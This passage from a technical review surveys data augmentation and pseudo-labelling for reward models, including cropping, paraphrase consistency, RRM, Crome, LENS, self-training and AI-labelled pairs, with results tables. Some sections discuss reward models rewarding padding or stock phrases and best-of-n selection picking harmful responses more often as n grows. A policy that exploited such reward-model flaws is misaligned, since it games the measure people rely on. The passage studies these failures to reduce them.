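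Because neither InfoRM's loss nor BNRM's has a length term, they are less likely to discard useful detail, but they can't be relied on to remove a preference for padding. InfoRM's distance penalty can also discourage good answers, because it applies to any answers unlike the SFT model's, including better ones. No loss of this kind can recover a distinction missing from the labels. If detail and padding always occur together in the training pairs, a project needs new pairs that separate them.

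## Making new training pairs from labelled ones

Data augmentation turns labelled pairs into new ones and labels them by a rule, without further human labelling. Some rules cover changes that should leave the preference as it was. For example, people who prefer answer A to answer B should still prefer it after both are reworded. Other rules cover changes that shift the preference in a known direction, such as inserting a false date, which makes an answer worse.

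An augmented pair contains no new human judgement, so any information it adds comes from the rule that generated it. With a frozen backbone and a linear head w, rewording an answer moves its hidden state by some δ. If rewording never matters, the score should stay the same, so w · δ = 0. In the earlier example, 700 comparisons left at least 580 of the head's 1,280 directions undetermined, and each new δ can determine one of them. But if people do care about the wording, the same constraint removes a real preference from the score. The resulting errors all affect the same kind of pair, so generating more pairs does not average them out.

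### Cropping clips of behaviour

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) augmented comparisons of simulated robots by cropping labelled pairs of 60-step clips in time. At every training update, it picks a length between 45 and 55 steps, cuts a stretch of that length from a random place in each clip, and keeps the original label. The two stretches must be equally long because a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. One labelled pair yields 1,441 different cropped pairs, but they overlap heavily, since all of them include steps 16 to 45 of both clips.

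SURF also uses pseudo-labelling, in which the reward model itself labels further pairs. Park and colleagues tested cropping and pseudo-labelling separately and together on a walking task with 100 comparisons, running each version five times. Each technique alone improved on PEBBLE, the method they built on, and the combination did best. They found the same pattern on two robot-arm tasks, one with 400 comparisons and one with 10,000.

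With both components, SURF beat PEBBLE on the walking task at 50, 100, 200 and 400 comparisons, with the largest gains at 50 and 100. This test does not show how much of each gain came from cropping. On a window-opening task, agents trained with SURF and 400 comparisons did as well as agents trained on the true reward. PEBBLE's developers had needed 2,500 comparisons to achieve this.

Multiplying the robot's state readings in the clips by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 also helped, but less than cropping the clips. Adding random noise to the readings made the agent perform worse, perhaps because noise can produce postures the robot was never in, whereas a crop contains only states it passed through.

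Cropping fails when a short moment decides the preference. Suppose the arm in clip A does little for 55 steps, worth 0.1 each, then pushes the window open in the last five, worth 3 each. The arm in clip B stays near the handle throughout, worth 0.3 per step, but never opens the window. Clip A is preferred because it totals 20.5 to clip B's 18. If the program keeps only the first 50 steps of each clip, A is worth 5 and B is worth 15, but the label still favours A. About half of all crops of clip A leave out the opening entirely, and each of them trains the network to score an idle arm above one near the handle.

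The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem. A walking robot earns its reward fairly evenly over a clip, so almost any crop is representative. Cropping also helped on the window task, but a program labelled those clips by adding up the rewards from each step. Human labellers may give much more weight to a single success or accident.

### Equal scores for paraphrases

The closest equivalent for text is rewording. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) showed that even leading reward models depend on wording and layout. They altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing, adding typos and putting spaces around punctuation. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always gives its answer in a box and the wrong one always gives it under a heading. Swapping these two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy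 from over 95% to 73%.

A simple way to make new training pairs is to paraphrase the labelled texts and keep the original labels. Wu and colleagues compared this with a stricter method that penalises the reward model for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently.

The stricter method can help when a reward model favours one style. For example, a good answer might score 2 and a bad one 1, while flowery paraphrases of them score 6 and 5. Both pairs are in the right order with a gap of 1, so the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for each and doesn't push the two styles' scores closer together. In best-of-n selection, the flowery bad answer would beat the plain good one by 5 to 2. The penalty corrects this because it applies to the difference of 4 between each answer's score and its paraphrase's.

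The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on the original RewardBench inputs and then on the altered ones.

| Area | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Equal scores for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

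Outside safety, training for equal scores raised accuracy on altered inputs by 3.2 to 4.3 points and lowered it on the originals by 1.7 to 4.2. On safety, accuracy fell on both altered and original inputs, so the smaller gap between them is not an improvement. In chat, the training also helped with alterations other than paraphrasing, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 15.9 to 8.3 points. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models for alignment, outputs obtained with the equal-score model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with an ordinary one.

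Training a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase equal scores assumes that the paraphrase keeps everything people care about. "I'm so sorry for your loss" and "I regret that your father died" convey similar facts, but many people would find the second cold. Training on such pairs teaches the model to ignore tone. A paraphrase can also break a poem's metre or drop the word "not", and the model would then learn to ignore those changes too.

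### Responses to other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made new pairs by moving existing responses to other prompts, without writing any new text. Joining one comparison with two others picked at random gives three prompts and six responses. The six responses form 15 pairs, and each pair can go with any of the three prompts, which makes 45 triples of a prompt and two responses. The label depends on how many of the two responses originally answered that prompt.

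| Responses that belong to the prompt | Label | Number of triples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The human label | 3 |
| One | That response wins | 24 |
| Neither | Tie | 18 |

Liu and colleagues used only the triples with the first comparison's prompt, which are the original comparison and 14 new triples. Eight of the new triples have a winner and six are ties.

Annotators may prefer a response because it answers the prompt better, or because of features unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or stock phrases. Both responses in an ordinary comparison are usually on topic, so a reward model can often predict the label without using the prompt. When the method pairs both responses with an unrelated prompt, any difference in length remains, but there is no longer a reason to prefer either response.

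The eight new triples with a winner also balance such features between winners and losers. Suppose 10% of chosen responses and no rejected ones begin with "Sure, here is the response:". The original chosen response wins four of these triples, and the original rejected response wins the other four. Half the losers are chosen responses from other comparisons and half are rejected ones, so the phrase appears in 5% of winners and 5% of losers. With the original comparison included, it appears in 5.6% of winners and 4.4% of losers, compared with 10% and 0% in the original data alone.

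Liu and colleagues added this phrase to 10% of their chosen responses and trained reward models with and without the new triples. They then added the phrase at random to a policy's responses. In best-of-n selection, the augmented reward model picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did.

They also claim to prove that the augmented data removes any causal link from such features to the label. That conclusion is too strong, because a network could give a length bonus only to on-topic responses. It would still fit the human labels, rank on-topic responses above off-topic ones, and score two off-topic responses equally. The new triples penalise only a bonus that applies regardless of the prompt. Networks probably learn that simpler bonus more easily, which may be why the method helps anyway.

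The experiments started from 700,000 comparisons, so they do not test the method with few labels. Most of the new triples were too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with ties labelled 0.5. Adding the originals gave 2.4 million training examples.

The average RewardBench score of the reward model built on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B rose from 80.6 to 84.2. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose training pairs for policies. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 48.3% with ODIN and 52.5% with RRM. The policy trained with RRM wrote responses 29% shorter than the one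 trained with the ordinary reward model. The RRM policy's win rate was still 51.7% without the ties, so most of the benefit came from the triples with a winner.

The rule that an on-topic response beats an off-topic one can be badly wrong. Suppose a user asks how to make a poison and both responses in the dataset explain how. A refusal written for another dangerous request, such as "I can't help with that", would be a better reply than either, but the rule labels it as worse than both because it counts as off topic. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem and note that the rule can also label a safe response and an unsafe one as a tie. They suggest using a safety model to remove such triples.

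Small datasets about a narrow subject may have a milder version of the problem. If most prompts are questions about refunds, an answer written for one customer may suit another customer's question better than the rejected response to that question.

### Improved and degraded rewrites

It is also much easier to tell a relevant response from an irrelevant one than a good answer from a slightly better one. To create closer pairs, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the responses. The method, Crome, resembles the use of edited captions as rejected responses, except that the language model is also used to determine which edits matter.

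Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists five attributes that determine the quality of a response to a given prompt. For a prompt requesting a table of two causes of global warming, it listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. For each attribute, the model then rewrites the rejected response to improve that attribute and the chosen response to worsen it. Each improved version counts as better than the rejected response, and each degraded version counts as worse than the chosen one, so five attributes give ten new pairs.

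Crome also attaches pairs of responses, including rewritten ones, to unrelated prompts and labels them as ties, as RRM does. For a tie with score gap g, the loss is

−½[ln σ(g) + ln σ(−g)],

which is lowest at g = 0. (The paper subtracts this term from the total loss, but training needs to add it.) These ties are meant to offset side effects of the rewriting. Making an answer more complete usually makes it longer, for example, so the improved versions could teach the network to favour length. In tests without any neutral pairs, Crome did worse on both RewardBench and reWordBench.

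A filter like the one in RRM then removes the pairs that an ordinary reward model already predicts well. This cuts the number of new pairs per original comparison from about eleven to about 2.5, so the final dataset is 3.5 times as large as the original. The filter can concentrate mistakes, because a good reward model's prediction won't match a wrong label, and the filter tends to keep such pairs. If 5% of the new pairs had wrong labels and the filter kept them all, they would make up 22% of the remaining new pairs. Srivastava and colleagues ran separate checks on the rewrites, which should reduce this problem.

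#### Robustness results

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, the dataset labelled by a language model. They rebuilt reWordBench because its data was not public. The table shows accuracy for a Gemma 2 9B reward model that takes both responses as input and predicts which is better. One version of Crome used Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model than Gemini, to write the new responses.

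| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome, Gemma rewrites | Crome, Gemini rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 75.2 | not given | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 87.1 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 67.9 | 72.7 |

Crome had no advantage on held-out pairs from the training collection but a large one on the other tests. With Gemini's rewrites, Crome did best on 21 of the 23 alterations in the rebuilt reWordBench. The gain was smaller for reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, which averaged 85.5 on RewardBench with Crome and 83.5 with RRM.

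In the table, RRM has a lower safety score than ordinary training, as one might expect from its treatment of refusals. But with the Bradley–Terry loss, RRM raised safety accuracy from 69.3% to 73.1%, so the evidence on whether it makes safety accuracy worse is mixed.

Crome reduced over-optimisation on dangerous requests but did not stop it. Srivastava and colleagues measured how often best-of-n selection picked a harmful response. As n increased from 2 to 32, the rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

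#### Preferences borrowed from the writing model

About 70% of the pairs in Crome's final dataset are new, and many of their labels depend on the judgement of the model that wrote them. Some of the gain may therefore come from Gemini's preferences instead of the original comparisons. When the weaker 27-billion-parameter model did the writing, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the remaining lead reflects the causal method. However, the weaker model may judge answers better than a 9-billion-parameter reward model does, so it could also pass on useful preferences.

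Srivastava and colleagues did not report a fairer test, in which the same language model labels an equal number of ordinary response pairs. If those pairs worked just as well, the controlled rewriting would add little.

In the paper's example of a table about global warming, the language model listed omitting essential details as a way to increase conciseness. A rewrite that followed this advice would count as an improvement even though most readers would find it worse. The model also treated format as part of quality, which is reasonable when someone asks for a table, but the paper gives formatting as an example of a shortcut. In effect, the writing model determines what counts as quality for each prompt.

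This could cause trouble in a project with few human labels. If its labellers value something that the writing model does not favour, the generated pairs that contradict their view may outnumber the human comparisons that support it. But 5,000 comparisons would need only about 50,000 rewrites, which many projects could afford. Nobody has yet shown how Crome performs with so few comparisons.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

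Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, made new training pairs by altering embeddings, so they didn't have to write new text. In their method, LENS, an embedding is the final hidden state that a frozen language model computes for a prompt and response. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is a vector e of 4,096 numbers.

LENS first trains a variational autoencoder, which compresses each embedding and then restores it. A small network, the encoder, outputs a mean and a variance for each of 16 numbers. A second network, the decoder, takes a random draw z from these distributions and tries to reconstruct e. The training loss is

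reconstruction error + KL − 0.1W,

where KL is the same penalty on information as in InfoRM. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the compressed forms of the chosen and rejected responses are. Subtracting it encourages the encoder to keep them apart.

LENS creates new embeddings by adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 to each of the 16 numbers. It keeps the most probable results and decodes them into full embeddings. Each new embedding keeps the label, chosen or rejected, of the response it was made from. A small reward head then trains on both the original and new embeddings.

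#### The ordering guarantee

Tao and colleagues prove that the noise cannot change the order of a pair if the original gap is large enough. Let r* be the best reward function that the head could learn. In the simplest case, the result is that with high probability

new gap ≥ original gap − 2L_r(L_g t + ε).

Here t limits the length of the noise vector, and ε is the largest reconstruction error. L_g limits how much the decoder can magnify a change, and L_r limits how quickly r* can change from one embedding to another. If the original gap is larger than the amount subtracted, the new pair has the same order as the original.

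The guarantee depends on the assumption that answers with nearby embeddings deserve similar scores. This is doubtful when two answers differ in one important detail, as a working program and a copy with a single bug do.

The bound is also loose. With 16 dimensions, a noise variance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, t is about 0.64. Tao and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of about 0.83 after training on 1,000 comparisons. If L_r and L_g were both 1, the gap could shrink by 2 × (0.64 + 0.83), or about 2.9. The average gap between the original responses was 2.86, so the theorem would not guarantee the order of even an average pair.

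LENS did much better than this in practice. Tao and colleagues used a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons as a stand-in for r*. By its scores, the average gap fell only from 2.86 to 2.64, and 93.9% of the new pairs kept their order. About 6% of the new labels were wrong by this measure, a low rate compared with how often human labellers disagree.

The derivation of a second theorem reverses an inequality. The theorem is meant to show that the new embeddings can improve the reward model once a project has more than about 66 comparisons, but the corrected derivation favours the method only below that number. This does not show that LENS fails on larger datasets, because the theorem compares only upper limits on the error, and the experiments are a better guide.

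#### Results and cost

The main experiments used 1,000 human comparisons from a dataset of chatbot dialogues and 1,000 from a dataset of summaries. Each reward model selected the best of 16 responses, and a gold reward model scored the selections. In the text-based methods, Llama wrote new responses and a separate reward model labelled them. The table shows the average gold score before and after augmentation increased the data to eight times its original size.

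| Method | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New text, all weights trained | 1.49 → 1.93 | 0.69 → 1.23 |
| New text, frozen backbone | 1.43 → 1.73 | 0.78 → 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 → 1.46 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| LENS | 1.43 → 2.20 | 0.78 → 1.48 |

These results are surprising, because the reward model that labelled the new text had trained on more than 100,000 comparisons and LENS had only 1,000. The compression itself may explain them, because every new embedding has passed through a 16-number summary that removes much of the incidental detail, much as the bottleneck in InfoRM does. In tests with four times the original data on the dialogues, reducing the noise variance to 0.001 lowered the gold score from 1.96 to 1.63, which is still above the 1.43 without augmentation. Training the head on reconstructed embeddings without noise would help to separate the effect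 of compression from that of noise.

LENS also worked with only 100 labelled comparisons, where expanding the data to four times its original size raised the gold score from 0.68 to 0.93. Gold scores have no natural unit, so it is hard to judge how much these gains matter in practice. Tao and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning language models on responses that the reward models had selected. GPT-4 preferred the model based on LENS to the one based on new text in 61% of comparisons.

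Making the new embeddings took 0.2 hours on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours for writing and labelling new text. The whole procedure took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2. The saving depends on keeping the backbone frozen, since any change to its weights would make the stored embeddings outdated. People also can't check an embedding's label by reading it, as they could with text.

### Assumptions, costs and failures

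Of the five methods, only cropping and LENS have been tried with 1,000 comparisons or fewer, and only LENS used human labels at that size.

| Method | What it assumes | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping in SURF | A shorter stretch of each clip keeps the preference | Almost none | A crop removes the moment that decided the label |
| Equal scores for paraphrases | Rewording does not change quality | A paraphrase of each training text | The network learns to ignore tone or altered meaning, and accuracy falls on ordinary inputs |
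| RRM | An on-topic response beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses tie | No new text, but 3.4 times as many training examples in the main test | A harmful answer counts as better than a refusal taken from another prompt |
| Crome | A language model can tell what matters and change one attribute at a time | About ten rewrites per comparison, plus checks | The writing model's preferences outweigh those of the labellers, or an edit changes something else |
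| LENS | Nearby embeddings deserve similar scores | 0.4 hours on one GPU in the main test, with a frozen backbone | A small but important error barely changes the embedding, and nobody can inspect the new examples |

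## Labelling unlabelled responses with a model

A language model can easily write new responses, but a person or a model still has to judge which is better. In SURF, the reward model itself supplied these judgements, called pseudo-labels. A stronger external model can also supply them.

### The self-training loop

The standard way for a reward model to label its own data is self-training. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, used a loop of four steps:

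1. Train a reward model on the labelled comparisons.
2. Use it to predict the better response in every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs where the predicted probability is at least 0.8, and add them to the labelled comparisons.
4. Restart from the original language model, train on the enlarged set, and return to step 2.

The loop discards the old pseudo-labels at the start of each round, so an early mistake may not persist. To test the loop, He et al. took about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. The table shows RewardBench averages.

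| Starting model | Labels used | Labels only | After three rounds | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 (a quarter) | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 (a sixteenth) | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |

Self-training closed 76% of the gap to full labelling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. Llama trained on a quarter of the labels without self-training scored 83.7, so self-training helped Llama about as much as 131,000 extra labels would have. Language models had supplied some of those labels, so self-training saved fewer than 131,000 human labels.

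Part of the gain may come from longer training. Each version trained for one epoch, but by the third round Llama's training set included about 308,000 pseudo-labelled pairs and was eight times as large as the labelled set. Malik and colleagues found that extra passes over the labelled pairs can add a few points, but He and colleagues did not test this.

A reward model can improve by training on its own confident predictions. Training on all of its predictions would gain nothing, because they already match its preferences. Suppose the model recognises correct arithmetic, and correct solutions also tend to state their assumptions. Training on the confident pairs teaches it to favour stated assumptions, which helps on pairs where the arithmetic is hard to check. However, if correct solutions also tend to be longer, the model learns to favour length in the same way.

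Gemma's results show that self-training can leave such a bias in place. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, which favour simpler answers, Gemma's accuracy was 36% before self-training and stayed between 35% and 38% in all three rounds. Even when trained on every label, it reached only 37.5%.

### When wrong labels share a cause

Suppose a project has 5,000 human comparisons and 50,000 unlabelled pairs. A confidence threshold keeps 15,000 of the unlabelled pairs, and 85% of their pseudo-labels are correct, which adds 12,750 correct labels and 2,250 wrong ones. If the errors are random, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by nearly six to one on every kind of pair, so the network still learns the right order, although with smaller score gaps.

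The same 2,250 errors do much more damage if they share a cause. Suppose they all occur on pairs of a padded answer and a short, accurate one. The threshold kept 2,500 such pairs, and the reward model preferred the short answer in only 250. The human data has only 100 such pairs, and people preferred the short answer in 80. The combined data therefore has 330 labels favouring the short answer and 2,270 favouring the padded one, so retraining teaches the model the opposite of what people preferred. The new model will probably prefer padding with more confidence, and the next round may keep even more of these pairs.

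The threshold also depends on calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Doubling every score turns a gap of 0.7 into 1.4 and raises the predicted probability from 0.67 to 0.80. The rankings stay the same, but the pair now passes the threshold. The Bradley–Terry loss encourages scores to grow in this way once a network has fitted its training pairs. If overconfidence caused 35,000 pairs to pass at 72% accuracy, the project would add 9,800 wrong labels, nearly twice its total number of human labels.

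He and colleagues could check calibration against the labels they had hidden. Before self-training, Gemma was underconfident at mid-range probabilities, and three rounds of self-training brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. A real project has to check calibration on held-out human comparisons. If 150 of them pass the confidence threshold and the model labels 85% of those correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is about 3 percentage points. A model can also be well calibrated overall and still make the same error on many pairs. In the example, the pseudo-labels are 85% accurate overall but only 10% accurate on the padded pairs.

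### The best and worst of many samples

Another way to reduce wrong labels is to create pairs that are easy to judge. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the policy. It then used a reward model to compare them in a tournament, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses of a new pair. Because the responses come from the policy, they resemble those that the reward model will later score.

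Pace and colleagues prove a bound on the labelling errors. They assume that the reward model's predicted probability is always within ε of the true share of people who prefer a response, and that the policy can write at least one pair on which everyone would agree. The model gives that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε. With enough samples, the pair it selects has a predicted probability at least as high, so the share of people who would agree with the new label is at least 1 − 2ε. For ε = 0.1, that share is at least 80%.

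The assumption about ε is strong because it must hold for every pair, including those with extreme scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models overrate the responses they pick as the best of 64. However, the best and worst responses usually differ so much in quality that a reward model may still rank them correctly.

Pace and colleagues trained the first reward model on half of a dataset's human comparisons (about 32,000 for Reddit summaries) and used the prompts from the other half to make new pairs. Self-training raised accuracy on held-out human labels by up to about 2.3%, whereas doubling the human data typically adds about 1%. Self-training also improved the responses that the reward model selected and the policies trained against that model. The gains were larger when the first reward model was better, so a project with only a few thousand labels should expect smaller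 gains.

### A few labels for each user

Labels are scarcer still when a reward model has to learn each user's preferences separately. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each user's comparisons with a shared pool of unlabelled responses. The pool contains single responses instead of pairs. For each user, the reward model labels a response as good or bad depending on whether its score is above or below a threshold.

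Using one score threshold for all prompts works only if scores are comparable across prompts. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but any threshold low enough to accept the chosen response that scored 1 also accepts the rejected one that scored 100. Subtracting each pair's mean changes both sets of scores to 0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of 0 separates chosen from rejected responses.

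Xu and colleagues therefore penalise the square of each pair's mean score, which is a quarter of the squared-sum penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used. For each user, they then fit a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that the response is a chosen one. They pseudo-label only the responses with a high or low probability, and retrain the reward head from new random weights.

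The table shows accuracy for users whose comparisons were in the training data. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated from human ratings, while the Reddit users are real annotators.

| Labels per user | Labels only | Unlabelled responses, no centring | Unlabelled responses, centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 50, milder differences between users | 70.9 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| HelpSteer2, 50, sharper differences | 65.4 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
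| Reddit summaries, 100 | 69.5 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.9 |

Adding the unlabelled responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring, but raised it slightly with centring. Centring without pseudo-labels changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so it mattered only when pseudo-labels were used. Discarding doubtful responses made little difference. In a test on HelpSteer2, labelling every response instead lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

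On votes by chatbot users, *PerSPL* reached 83.0% with 25 labels per user, compared with 81.3% for the best alternative. For new users with 12 labels each, the figures were 81.0% and 78.4%. These label counts exclude the millions of comparisons used earlier to train the backbone, a frozen *Skywork-Reward-V2* model.

The gain from unlabelled responses also depends on which language models generated them. In a test with simulated users and 20% of the labels flipped, the gain was 3.2 points when the unlabelled responses came from the same models as the labelled ones, and 0.7 points when they all came from other models.

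### A fixed rating scale

Scores are also easier to compare across prompts if the reward model uses a fixed scale. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the model predicts the probability that a response gets each rating from 1 to 9. It then calculates the probability that the chosen response gets a higher rating than the rejected one. For example, if the chosen response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the rejected response is certain to get a 6, the probability is 0.6. Some training pairs have quality labels, which tie bad responses to ratings 1–3, normal ones to 4–6 and good ones to 7–9.

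The paper tests what it calls semi-supervised training on 31,000 role-playing comparisons with quality labels. Adding an equal number of "unlabelled" general comparisons raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from 65.4 to 70.2. The added pairs lacked only quality labels and still recorded which response was preferred. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model also improved with the extra pairs, from 63.5 to 66.3. The experiment therefore shows that a project can manage with fewer quality labels, but not that it can manage with fewer comparisons.

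The quality labels also improved calibration, which would make pseudo-labels safer to use. On RewardBench, they reduced the average gap between a 32-billion-parameter model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

### Sampling several judgements of the same pair

A project can sample several judgements of the same pair from a generative reward model and measure how often they agree. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this agreement to train without human labels. In each round, the model judges every pair eight times. A verdict for the first response counts as −1 and one for the second as +1. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels, and the sign of the sum gives the new pseudo-label.

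Suppose three of the eight verdicts favour the second response, which gives an average of −0.25, while three of four earlier pseudo-labels favoured it, giving +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the new pseudo-label favours the second response. If the two averages cancel, the pair has no effect in that round. Reinforcement learning then gives verdicts a reward of 1 if they match the pseudo-label and −1 if they do not. Matching judgements whose reasoning is most similar to the others get a bonus of 0.1.

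The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on existing labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Majority vote of the current judgements | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| *ConsistRM* without the bonus | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| *ConsistRM* | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Without the bonus, *ConsistRM* did about as well as training on labels. With the bonus, it did slightly better. For the smaller model, most of the bonus's effect came from JudgeBench, which favours consistent judges because a verdict counts only if the model repeats it after the two responses swap places. Both Qwen models could already judge responses fairly well, so the method may mostly make them use that ability more reliably.

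Agreement among a model's verdicts is a poor guide to correctness when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. If each verdict on a pair has a 70% chance of being wrong, the majority of eight independent verdicts is wrong 81% of the time, right 6% of the time and tied otherwise. Liang and colleagues cite similar warnings about majority votes. They use pseudo-labels from earlier rounds to smooth out chance variation, but these come from versions of the same model and may repeat its errors.

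Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, check sampled judgements against human labels instead. They first train a language model on examples of worked reasoning, then have it judge each labelled pair of responses several times without seeing the label. They pair each judgement that reaches the right verdict with each one that reaches the wrong verdict, so two right and three wrong judgements give six pairs. They then train the model on these pairs with a version of DPO, giving more weight to pairs in which the model generated both judgements with high confidence.

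This expands the training data without adding new preference labels, so the verdicts are as reliable as the human labels. The reasoning may still be bad, since a model that guesses is right half the time. With 3,000 comparisons and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, *GFRIEND* scored 80.4 on RewardBench, compared with 61.2 for a Bradley–Terry model. On a set of medical questions, *GFRIEND* scored 83% and the Bradley–Terry model scored 68%.

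The Bradley–Terry baseline scored 46.7% and 44.2% on two other tests, worse than guessing, so it looks poorly tuned and probably exaggerates the gain. The untrained Llama judge, which scored 65.0 on RewardBench and 51% on the medical questions, is a better baseline. Some of the improvement may also come from the additional data in the reasoning examples.

### Using a stronger model to write or score responses

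A stronger model can supply judgements that the reward model could not make itself. The simplest approach, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), asks a language model which of two existing responses is better. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the label before the second response is written. A language model writes one response and is then told to write a better or worse one according to listed criteria. In one example, the first summary of a Reddit post mentions that a family had called their breakdown service before the police sent for a tow truck, and the deliberately worse summary leaves this out.

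Shen and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between wrong labels and unnatural responses. Training on generated pairs is equivalent to training on real ones with each pair weighted by

w = probability in the generated data / probability in the real data.

Clean data almost never contains a wrong label on a clear-cut pair, so such a label gets a very large weight. In *RMBoost*, the weight depends on how much the instruction changes the probability of the second response. The derivation assumes that the model writing the response always follows the instruction. In practice, the model may fail to make a response better or worse as instructed, so Shen and colleagues also filter the pairs.

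Pairs generated with Google's PaLM 2-L were added to three datasets of about 15,000, 34,000 and 93,000 comparisons. The table shows how this changed accuracy, averaged over four small backbones. RLCD uses two contrasting prompts, one to generate a better response and the other a worse one.

| Added pairs | Long answers to questions | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | −3.6 | −3.0 | −1.4 |
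| West-of-N | −2.7 | +2.1 | −0.1 |
| RLCD | 0.0 | +3.5 | +1.1 |
| *RMBoost* | +2.8 | +4.1 | +1.8 |

RLAIF pairs lowered accuracy with every backbone on every dataset. West-of-N also did worse than in the experiments of Pace and colleagues. This may be because Shen and colleagues, by their description, started from a reward model trained on AI labels, whereas Pace and colleagues used human comparisons for summaries and dialogues.

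*RMBoost*'s gain depended on the criteria. With the smallest Gemini backbone, human labels alone gave 63.7% on the question-answering data, and *RMBoost* raised this to 68.0%. Replacing the criteria with general words such as "good" and "bad" removed the whole gain. The gain also depended on which model wrote the pairs. On the same test, pairs written by GPT-4 gave 66.0%, while those written by the weaker GPT-3.5 gave 63.3%, slightly less than human labels alone.

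In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a stronger model only for difficult cases. They train a policy against an ensemble of three reward models and save the responses it generates. They select the half on which the three models' scores vary most, and from that half they keep the 50% whose gradients suggest the most influence on the policy. GPT-4 rates this remaining quarter from 1 to 5. They then train the reward models on these ratings and train the policy again.

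This method has GPT-4 rate the responses the reward model is unsure about, whereas self-training keeps the ones it is confident about. A reward model's own label on a doubtful response is close to random, but a better judge's label can be very informative. The first reward model, built on Gemma 2B, was 62.3% accurate on comparisons about helpfulness. Retraining on GPT-4's ratings without selecting doubtful responses gave 66.4%, and the full method gave 69.3%.

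Disagreement within an ensemble is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. If all three reward models make the same mistake, the response never reaches GPT-4. The scores may also differ only because the loss doesn't align the constant offsets in the models' scores.

### Labelling for itself or with outside help

When a reward model labels its own data, the labels add no new evidence about what people want. The only new information comes from seeing which features tend to occur together in the responses. If a stronger model does the labelling, the labels also draw on what it has learned about facts, code and human judgement, so they can correct errors that the reward model would repeat.

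Pseudo-labels from self-training reflect the original labellers' preferences and the leanings that the backbone acquired in pretraining. They may then look like extra evidence for those leanings. Labels from a stronger model instead reflect the preferences of that model's developers and labellers. The RLAIF results may partly reflect a mismatch between those preferences and the original labellers', although labelling errors could also explain them. PaLM 2-L is an old model, and current ones probably make fewer errors.

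Only some of the experiments measured how many labels a method replaced.

| Method | Labels at the start | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, self-training | 43,750, some from AI | Slightly better than 175,000 labels |
| Pace and colleagues, self-training | Half of each dataset | About as good as the full dataset, or better |
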